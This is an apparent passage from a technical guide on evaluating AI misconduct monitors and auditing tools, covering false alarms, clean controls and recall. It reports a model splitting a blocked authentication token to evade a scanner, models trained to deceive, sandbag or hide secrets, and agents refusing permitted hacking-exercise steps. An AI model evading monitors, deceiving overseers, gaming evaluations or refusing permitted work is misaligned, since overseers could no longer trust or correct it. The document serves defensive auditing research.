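Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, especially at the extremes, but the table suggests that detecting 90% of misconduct at a false alarm rate of 0.01% requires an AUROC of about 0.9998.

The 1% false-alarm rate in the sabotage tests also applies to single steps. If the steps were independent, an honest session of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm, by the formula for searches with many candidates. The researchers also set the cut-off on the same innocent steps they used to calculate the reported rate, so the rate on new sessions could be higher.

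Hollinsworth and colleagues used a 2% false-alarm rate for a different test, in which models denied having hidden goals. They trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials when the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, but only 2%, no better than guessing, when it identified a free user. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users, in which case the probe has no falsehood to detect. A developer therefore can't assume the detection rate in one setting holds in another, even if the false-alarm rate is the same in both.

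### Training when bad cases are scarce

Search developers usually have many answerable queries and have to make unanswerable ones. Developers of AI monitors have the opposite shortage, with plenty of innocent transcripts but few examples of real misconduct. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a FAR.AI study, found that using many innocent examples helps a probe learn more from a few bad ones.

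Training sets often contain a far higher share of misconduct than live traffic, so a monitor's probabilities need the odds correction described for null options. The sabotage probes, for example, were trained on equal numbers of true and false statements. Suppose a monitor trained on a similarly balanced set reports a 99% chance of misconduct, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one in 10,000 live transcripts contains misconduct, the true odds are 9,999 times lower, and the chance is about 1%.

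Some developers train a probe to detect one kind of misconduct instead of falsehoods in general. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. A narrow probe may be easier to test, but a negative result gives no information about other kinds of misconduct.

### Making the monitor quote its evidence

A language model acting as a monitor can describe misconduct that never happened. Requiring it to quote the transcript adds a step similar to the sufficiency check in search. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the transcript. A second model or a person then has to judge whether those words establish the accusation.

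Suppose a monitor reports that an agent deleted a test to hide a failure, and it quotes the command that removed the file "test_login.py". The quotation passes the first check because the command is in the transcript. But if the user had asked the agent to remove the old login tests, the accusation is false. The quotation is relevant but not enough to support the accusation, so the second check has to include the user's instructions as well.

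*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) uses verbatim quotes in a related task, extracting descriptions of agents' behaviour from research papers. For a small set of papers, the researchers also reviewed the output sentence by sentence. For a larger set of 211 papers, which yielded 3,455 descriptions, they used only the quotation check. This check scales easily because a program can do it, but it can't detect when the model has misread a sentence it quoted correctly.

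Some misconduct cannot be shown by quoting a single line. If an agent fails to mention a broken test, the monitor must quote the failed result and also establish that the final report omits it. OpenAI describes an incident in which a scanner blocked a model's attempt to use an authentication token. The model then split the token into two fragments and reassembled it later in the session. Each step could look acceptable on its own. A monitor required to find one conclusive quotation would miss such a case, so it should be able to cite several passages together.

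At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the monitor in the earlier example raises 90 real alarms and 1,000 false ones. If an evidence check rejects 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, about 86 real and 100 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 8% to 46%. A developer can test whether a quotation requirement comes close to this by running the same monitor with and without it on the same clean controls and known bad transcripts, then comparing the false-alarm and miss rates.

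A probe can't quote the transcript, because it reads activations instead of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an autoencoder that turns activations into text, but that text is a generated explanation and can't replace a passage from the transcript.

### When the traffic or the model changes

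A conformal limit on false alarms holds only while new innocent transcripts resemble the clean controls. These transcripts can change when the firm gives its agent a new tool or longer tasks. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not work well on long ones. One common design, which takes a weighted average over all the words, raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Using the highest-scoring words instead of the average improved results.

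If a model starts to misbehave in a new way, its innocent transcripts may look the same as before. In that case the limit on false alarms still holds, but the monitor can miss most of the new misconduct. For example, a cut-off that catches 90% of 200 known bad transcripts may not catch 90% of transcripts whose misconduct is unlike anything in the 200.

Fixing a model can also change which failures remain. OpenAI turned failures of its long-running model into new tests and improved the model's behaviour on them. It then evaluated its new monitoring by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But if the remaining failures differ from the recorded ones, the detection rate on old incidents could be too optimistic.

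*Monitoring Monitorability* lists reasons why a model's written reasoning may become less informative over time, which is a further risk for monitors that read it. Developers may penalise long reasoning, which encourages models to compress it, and larger models may rely on it less. A developer who changes the model should therefore rerun both the clean controls and the known bad transcripts, since measuring only false alarms would not reveal this loss of information.

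### Searching a collection of transcripts

Researchers also search finished transcripts for behaviour that no monitor was set up to detect. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on which a model scored unexpectedly low. The researchers used a tool called Inspect Scout to read some low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent had declined to perform key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". Different generations of models refused in different words, and some refusals contained no obvious keywords, so a keyword search could return nothing even though the collection contained refusals. A language model that reads each transcript for a described pattern can find more of them, but it could also make a false match on any transcript it reads.

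Classifiers that need little compute can reduce how much the language model has to read. OpenAI's LASER method combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out useful examples for safety evaluations. In another project, OpenAI looks for subtle signs in users' reactions that a model has failed them, which can reveal failures nobody thought to describe. This approach could miss misconduct that doesn't affect how the user responds.

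Tests on computer security logs suggest that finding most of the evidence is easier than avoiding false matches. In *LEGION* (2026), AI agents searched logs for traces of cyberattacks. They found 82% to 88% of the indicators of an attack, such as a suspicious address, but only 61% to 72% of the indicators they reported were correct. A tester also needs logs that contain no attack to measure how often such an agent reports one anyway.

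Query performance prediction estimates which of many queries a search engine has handled badly. It has no obvious counterpart in an alarm monitor, which applies the same description to every transcript. It would make more sense for a team that searches one archive for 30 kinds of behaviour and wants to know which searches failed. Empty queries would still be a problem, though, because a search for agents that hide failed tests could return a coherent set of transcripts in which agents reported their failed tests honestly.

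The team can measure recall more directly by planting known examples in the archive. If the search finds 18 of 20, its recall is about 90%, though with so few examples the true figure could be from about 70% to 99%. The team can also read a random sample of the transcripts that the search rejected, but this works only for common behaviour. If 300 such transcripts contain no cases, the rate among the rejected transcripts is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 transcripts.

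The search should also record which transcripts it couldn't read. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tried language models as monitors, some commercial models performed worse than open models because their providers blocked requests. A program that treats a blocked request as a clean result will report no misconduct in transcripts it never read. A better report would be: "The search read 9,700 of 10,000 transcripts and found no agent that hid a failed test. It found 18 of 20 planted examples. The provider blocked the other 300, so nobody has checked them."

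## Applying these methods to tools that audit AI models

A monitor checks what an AI system did, while an audit looks for tendencies the system may not have shown yet. Suppose the firm with the help pages fine-tunes an open model on its support chats and wants to know, before employees use it, whether the training gave it a hidden behaviour. The query is "What unusual behaviour did this model learn?" The candidates are all the behaviours anyone could describe, but for many models the right answer is "none".

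Several recent tools answer this kind of question in words. Researchers develop them on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a specific hidden behaviour, so they can check the tools' answers against it. But a test that contains only model organisms is like a search test in which every query has an answer. It measures how often a tool finds the hidden behaviour but doesn't show what the tool does with a model that has no hidden behaviour.

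### Adapters that make a model describe itself

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built nearly 700 fine-tuned models in eight categories, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. They trained a single adapter on most of the categories at once to make each model describe its behaviour when asked. A second training stage favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

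The adapter also works on models unlike those it was trained on. One such model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. It reported 16 of those behaviours with the adapter and two without it. But Shenoy and colleagues report a high false-positive rate. When a model has none of the behaviours used in training, the adapter tends to make it report some of them anyway. This was especially common with the unmodified base model, where many of the reported behaviours were made up.

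The training explains much of this. Every model in the training set had a behaviour to describe, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer. In the second stage, a language model scored each description from 1 to 10. A bland reply such as "I try to be helpful" earned 3 or 4 points, and an invented behaviour earned 1 or 2. A reply needed at least 7 points to be the preferred one in a pair, so bland replies could only appear as the rejected one. This scoring suits models with a hidden behaviour, but it also discourages the replies that would be closest to the truth for a model without one.

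An obvious remedy is to add clean models labelled "no unusual behaviour" to the training set, much as a developer adds null candidates when training a ranker. Shenoy and colleagues suggest an abstention mechanism as future work. Adding clean models might also reduce correct reports. In one of their experiments, adding models with harmless roles, such as a safety-focused medical expert, cut correct reports of misaligned behaviour from 40.5% to 25.6% on average, perhaps because the adapter learned to favour harmless answers. These models weren't clean controls, since each had a role to report. The figures also don't show whether false reports fell, so it isn't clear whether the adapter became more accurate or only less likely to report harm.

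The tests on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, show why clean controls matter. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two sandbagging models that ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models with other planted misbehaviour. If an auditor thought there was a 10% chance that a model was sandbagging, one such report would raise that estimate to only 19%.

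A hundred responses from the same model would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 33% from one of 16%. But the auditor also needs to know how much the rate varies between honest models. If some honest models produced these claims 30% of the time, they would look like sandbaggers however often the auditor asked. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no benign models of this size to use as controls.

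A narrower question, such as whether a model has a particular behaviour, at least allows the adapter to report absence. After Shenoy and colleagues added yes/no questions to the training, the adapter could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a model had a named behaviour. An auditor could ask about 30 worrying behaviours and accept "no" for all of them. But if the adapter wrongly answered "yes" 10% of the time and its errors were independent, it would report at least one of the 30 behaviours in 96% of models that had none of them.

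### SAR and its control

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each model they audit. Their method, SAR, requires the developer's fine-tuning data. It averages the model's activations on prompts from that data and subtracts the average on ordinary prompts. The difference is a direction that should represent what the model learned. SAR then trains the adapter to move the model's activations towards this direction while the model answers general questions about itself. Another loss term encourages the model to describe the learned behaviour in plain English instead of acting it out.

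Kutsyk and Zieliński tested SAR on eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a secret code, and the eighth was a control. They asked each model 100 questions, repeating each question five times. Of all responses, 59% with an introspection adapter and 29% with SAR described a distinctive behaviour that didn't match the real one. Labels from independent raters suggest a smaller improvement, with the introspection adapter's rate 1.3 to 1.7 times SAR's.

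Even a 29% rate of false reports is high when an auditor asks repeatedly. The paper's main score counts a question as a success if any of its five responses names the right behaviour. If every response to every question had an independent 29% chance of being a false report, 82% of questions would also produce at least one false report.

The control was a model fine-tuned on 3,300 ordinary instructions with human-written answers. This data contains no hidden behaviour, but it slightly reinforces the model's habit of giving thorough answers, and answers that reported this habit earned credit. The model mentioned the habit in response to 55% of questions with no adapter, 72% with SAR and 36% with the introspection adapter. These figures therefore measure whether a tool notices a harmless trait, and a tool that correctly reported "nothing unusual" every time would have scored zero. The breakdown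 of wrong answers is more useful to an auditor, because it separates invented behaviours from ordinary remarks that any chatbot might make. On the control, most of the introspection adapter's wrong answers were invented behaviours, and SAR invented fewer.

SAR has no natural way to report that there is nothing to find. The difference between two averages is almost never exactly zero, so there is almost always a direction to describe, just as every query has a nearest page. The prompts used to train the adapter are also worded as if there is something to find. In one example, the model must continue an answer that begins "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that".

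Another of Kutsyk and Zieliński's experiments comes closer to testing for absence. They saved the French-switching model at five points during its training and trained a SAR adapter for each. The fine-tuning data was the same each time, but at the first two points the model had learned little or none of the behaviour. SAR reported the behaviour for at most 8% of questions at those points and for more than 50% at the other three. This suggests that SAR responds to what the model has learned and doesn't simply summarise the data. But the score counts only reports of French, so it doesn't show whether SAR invented other behaviours at the early points.

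### How confident is an activation oracle?

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It can sometimes name a secret that the other model never writes, but its answers don't indicate how reliable they are. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence. Their target models had learned to hint at one of 20 secret words without ever naming it. The table shows the range across four oracles, with 6,000 answers for each oracle and method.

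| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.404–0.531 | 0.562–0.783 |
| The probability of the label "very high" among five labels | 22–43% | 0.635–0.813 | 0.069–0.425 |
| The probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.666–0.905 | 0.037–0.255 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.724–0.887 | 0.057–0.177 |
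| Scores for a fixed list of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.922–0.959 | 0.078–0.131 |

The written number was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong.

Scoring the fixed list of 20 words separated right answers from wrong ones best on every oracle and produced more right answers. When an oracle writes freely, it may give a generic word such as "secret" or "password" instead of the real one. Most wrong free-text answers contained none of the listed words, and in a third to a half of those cases, scoring the list found the right one. If an auditor can't list the possible answers in advance, agreement among samples is the most reliably calibrated choice. Five models with known secrets are enough to tune how much the samples vary. With more labelled data, rescaling the probability of the answer word works about as well and requires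 sampling one answer instead of 20.

Every target model hid one of the 20 words, so the study doesn't show how these methods behave when there is no secret. The fixed-list method can't report that there is no secret, because it always picks a word. As with the softmax loss described at the beginning, one word can also get a high confidence even if the oracle assigns all 20 very low probabilities.

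Adding a null option to the list, such as "there is no secret word", would help the oracle report that a model has no secret. The option's raw score would need correcting because the method adds up log-probabilities over every token, so a longer phrase usually gets a lower total. The auditor can choose the correction by running the oracle on clean models and on models with known secrets. Alternatively, the auditor can report no secret when the highest confidence falls below a cut-off, but the cut-off also has to be set using clean models.

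### Why silence from an oracle proves little

A free-text oracle can abstain simply by answering only when its samples agree. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases had an answer.

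The filter therefore makes a positive answer trustworthy, but an empty result is very weak evidence that a model has no secret. Every case tested had a secret, and the filter returned nothing for about 81% of them. Even if it always returned nothing for clean models, an auditor who began with a 50% estimate that a model had a secret would lower it only to 45% after an empty result.

Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles answer "No" to many yes/no questions whatever the activations contain, so a "No" can be weak evidence. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. The default cut-off discarded this useful information, and an auditor who read only the text would have missed most of the sycophancy.

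Training an oracle on the model under audit can make it worse at revealing what that model hides. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to hide a word while giving hints about it, then trained oracles on their activations. An oracle trained on the model it audited recovered the hidden word in only 35% of cases, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model and 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets. The word was still detectable inside the audited model's own oracle, which had apparently learned not to report it. With models trained to refuse questions about their secret, all the oracles did worse and differed less.

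Introspection adapters show a similar weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues added a behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% to 26% of responses. The rate was 8% to 10% when the model had the behaviour throughout the adapter's training. The adapter may learn to treat a feature that is always present as part of the baseline. An auditor who measures recall only on newly added behaviours could therefore overestimate how well the tool finds those that were there from the start.

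The choice of layer also matters. One of the oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested was 6% accurate with activations from halfway through the target model and 41% accurate with activations from three quarters of the way through. An auditor who picked the wrong layer could easily conclude that there was nothing to find.

### False details and a noise floor

A natural language autoencoder explains activations without being asked a question, so it avoids the risk that a question could suggest an answer, as it could with an oracle. One model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, a second turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for recovering the original. But the autoencoder writes an explanation for every activation, even when there is nothing interesting to explain.

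The explanations often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example in which the text was about Korean historical records and the explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several nearby points were more likely to be true. The researchers found these patterns by checking claims about the text against the text itself. They couldn't check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way, so the error rate for those is unknown.

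The researchers measured a noise floor for one claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They generated explanations at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation indicated this suspicion. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. On ten of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a suspicion.

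The two flagged transcripts are near misses, like the page on parking in Lisbon. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 8% on an evaluation might be no higher than the true rate on ordinary work. The 4% noise floor also applies only to checking 50 explanations per transcript. If each explanation had the same independent chance of a false flag, checking 500 would raise the floor to about 34%.

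Paired comparisons avoid some of these problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, which should make the model less suspicious. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They recommend using the measure to compare conditions, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The method can also miss suspicions. On a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number that openly stated suspicion, because 50 points cover only a small part of a long response.

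### Ten guesses and no clean models

Researchers usually compare auditing tools by giving them to an AI agent and counting how often it finds a planted behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide 56 models for this in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, using different training methods, and trained the models not to confess. The agent can chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then submits up to ten predictions, and the audit succeeds if any matches the planted behaviour.

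The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool in the study, which has the model continue many different pieces of text. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for an agent with an introspection adapter.

These scores measure recall and ignore false alarms. If a run lists ten different behaviours and one matches, it counts as a complete success, although the other nine are probably wrong. Scoring this way is like checking whether a relevant page appears in the top ten results. It suits a team with time to investigate ten leads, but not a decision about whether to release a model.

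It also doesn't penalise guessing. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours could list the same ten for every model without examining them and succeed on 71% of them, more than the agent achieved with any tool. The agent doesn't have that list, but it may know which misbehaviours researchers tend to plant. A useful baseline would be an agent that writes ten predictions without access to the model.

All 56 models in the benchmark have a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions repeatedly state this. The agent may submit fewer than ten predictions, but "no hidden behaviour" would always be wrong. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. An agent auditing such a model with these instructions would also start from a false premise.

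False leads still affect the results indirectly, because they can make an auditor miss the real behaviour. One tool changes a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered model often admits to misalignment it doesn't have. Agents followed up these admissions instead of exploring further, and their success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate with chat alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues' own quality checks show a better way to treat reports, which is to test them by rerunning the prompts. The researchers used a language model to scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. It found that some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. A mistake in the training data caused this real side effect, so the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models. The scan also flagged other behaviours, but these appeared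 in less than 1% of responses when the researchers reran the relevant prompts about 17,000 times.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have side effects, so an auditing tool's unexpected report about a supposedly clean control model isn't always false. Someone has to test whether the model really behaves that way before counting the report as a false alarm.

Some experiments do include control runs with nothing to find. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite work by Jack Lindsey, who inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. The model reported about 20% of the inserted concepts and gave no false reports in the control runs. Its positive reports were therefore informative, but it missed so many concepts that the absence of a report was not. Without the control runs, the success rate would have shown the low recall but not whether the positive reports were informative.

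### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

After finding a behaviour, an auditor often wants to know what caused it. Training-data attribution ranks training examples by their estimated influence on a particular output. Like a search engine, it always returns a top result, even if no single example caused the output.

Sometimes a model's odd behavior has a clear cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to examine the model's activations and found that they seemed to represent the user's first language as Russian. This led them to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

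In other cases, the auditor searches the wrong data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had agents investigate a model whose misbehaviour depended on documents about an invented research paper. These documents were in the data for the model's first stage of training. Agents that could search only that data often found them almost immediately. Agents that could also search data from later stages did worse because they searched mainly the later data. A result from the later data might have seemed plausible, but that data did not contain the documents that explained the behaviour.

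A developer can test an attribution method on outputs that no training example caused. For instance, the developer could tell the model to answer in Russian, then use the method to look for training examples that caused the Russian answer. The instruction caused it, so the method should not single out the faulty translations. A second test removes the highest-ranked examples and retrains the model. If the behaviour remains just as strong, those examples weren't necessary for it, though others like them may have had the same effect. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so a developer would probably run this test on a smaller model. Influence scores from both tests can help set a cut-off below which the method reports that it found no responsible example.

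### Running an audit that can find nothing

The following procedure adapts the earlier advice on test sets and cut-offs to audits. The firm could use it on its fine-tuned support model.

1. Define a finding. A useful definition includes the behaviour, what triggers it, and how much more often it occurs than in a comparison model. "The model is biased" is too vague to confirm or reject.

2. Make clean controls. Fine-tune several copies of the same base model on ordinary data, with the same settings and about as many examples as the model under audit. Include some with harmless habits, such as a cheerful tone, because a tool may mistake these for something worse. The unmodified base model is a useful addition but can't replace the others, since a tool might react to any sign of fine-tuning.

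3. Plant known behaviours in other copies, using more than one training method. When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed only the fine-tuning settings for one behaviour, the introspection adapter's hit rate fell from 100% to 10%. Train some of the models to deny the behaviour, and plant some behaviours before training the auditing tool.

4. Give every part of the audit a null option. Ask "Does this model have an unusual behaviour, and if so, what is it?" instead of "What is this model hiding?" Tell the agent that some models are clean, don't reveal which, and let it submit an empty report.

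5. Fix the cut-off before examining the real model. Run the complete audit on each control and record its highest score for any behaviour. With 20 controls, the highest of these 20 scores gives a false-alarm rate of just under 5%, by the conformal rule described earlier. Each control counts once, however many responses it produces, because responses from one model tend to share the same errors. The number of questions, samples and tools must also stay the same, since every extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm.

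6. Check each finding in the model's behaviour. Write prompts that should trigger it and similar prompts that shouldn't, then run both on the real model and on a control. A description from an adapter or an oracle is a lead, and this comparison provides the evidence. If a behaviour never appears, record it as unconfirmed, because the tool may have identified a real behaviour and invented its trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that both kinds of adapter often do this.

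7. Measure recall on the planted behaviours with the same cut-off, and report it for each kind of behaviour and training method. Suppose the audit finds 12 of 20. Its recall is about 60%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the firm thought there was a 10% chance that its model had a hidden behaviour of this kind, an audit that found nothing would lower that chance only to about 4.5%.

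8. State the result together with its limits. For the firm's model, the report could be: "The audit found no hidden behaviour above a cut-off that a clean model has less than a 5% chance of exceeding. In tests, it found 12 of 20 planted behaviours, including 3 of the 10 in models trained to deny them. It did not test for behaviours that the base model already had."
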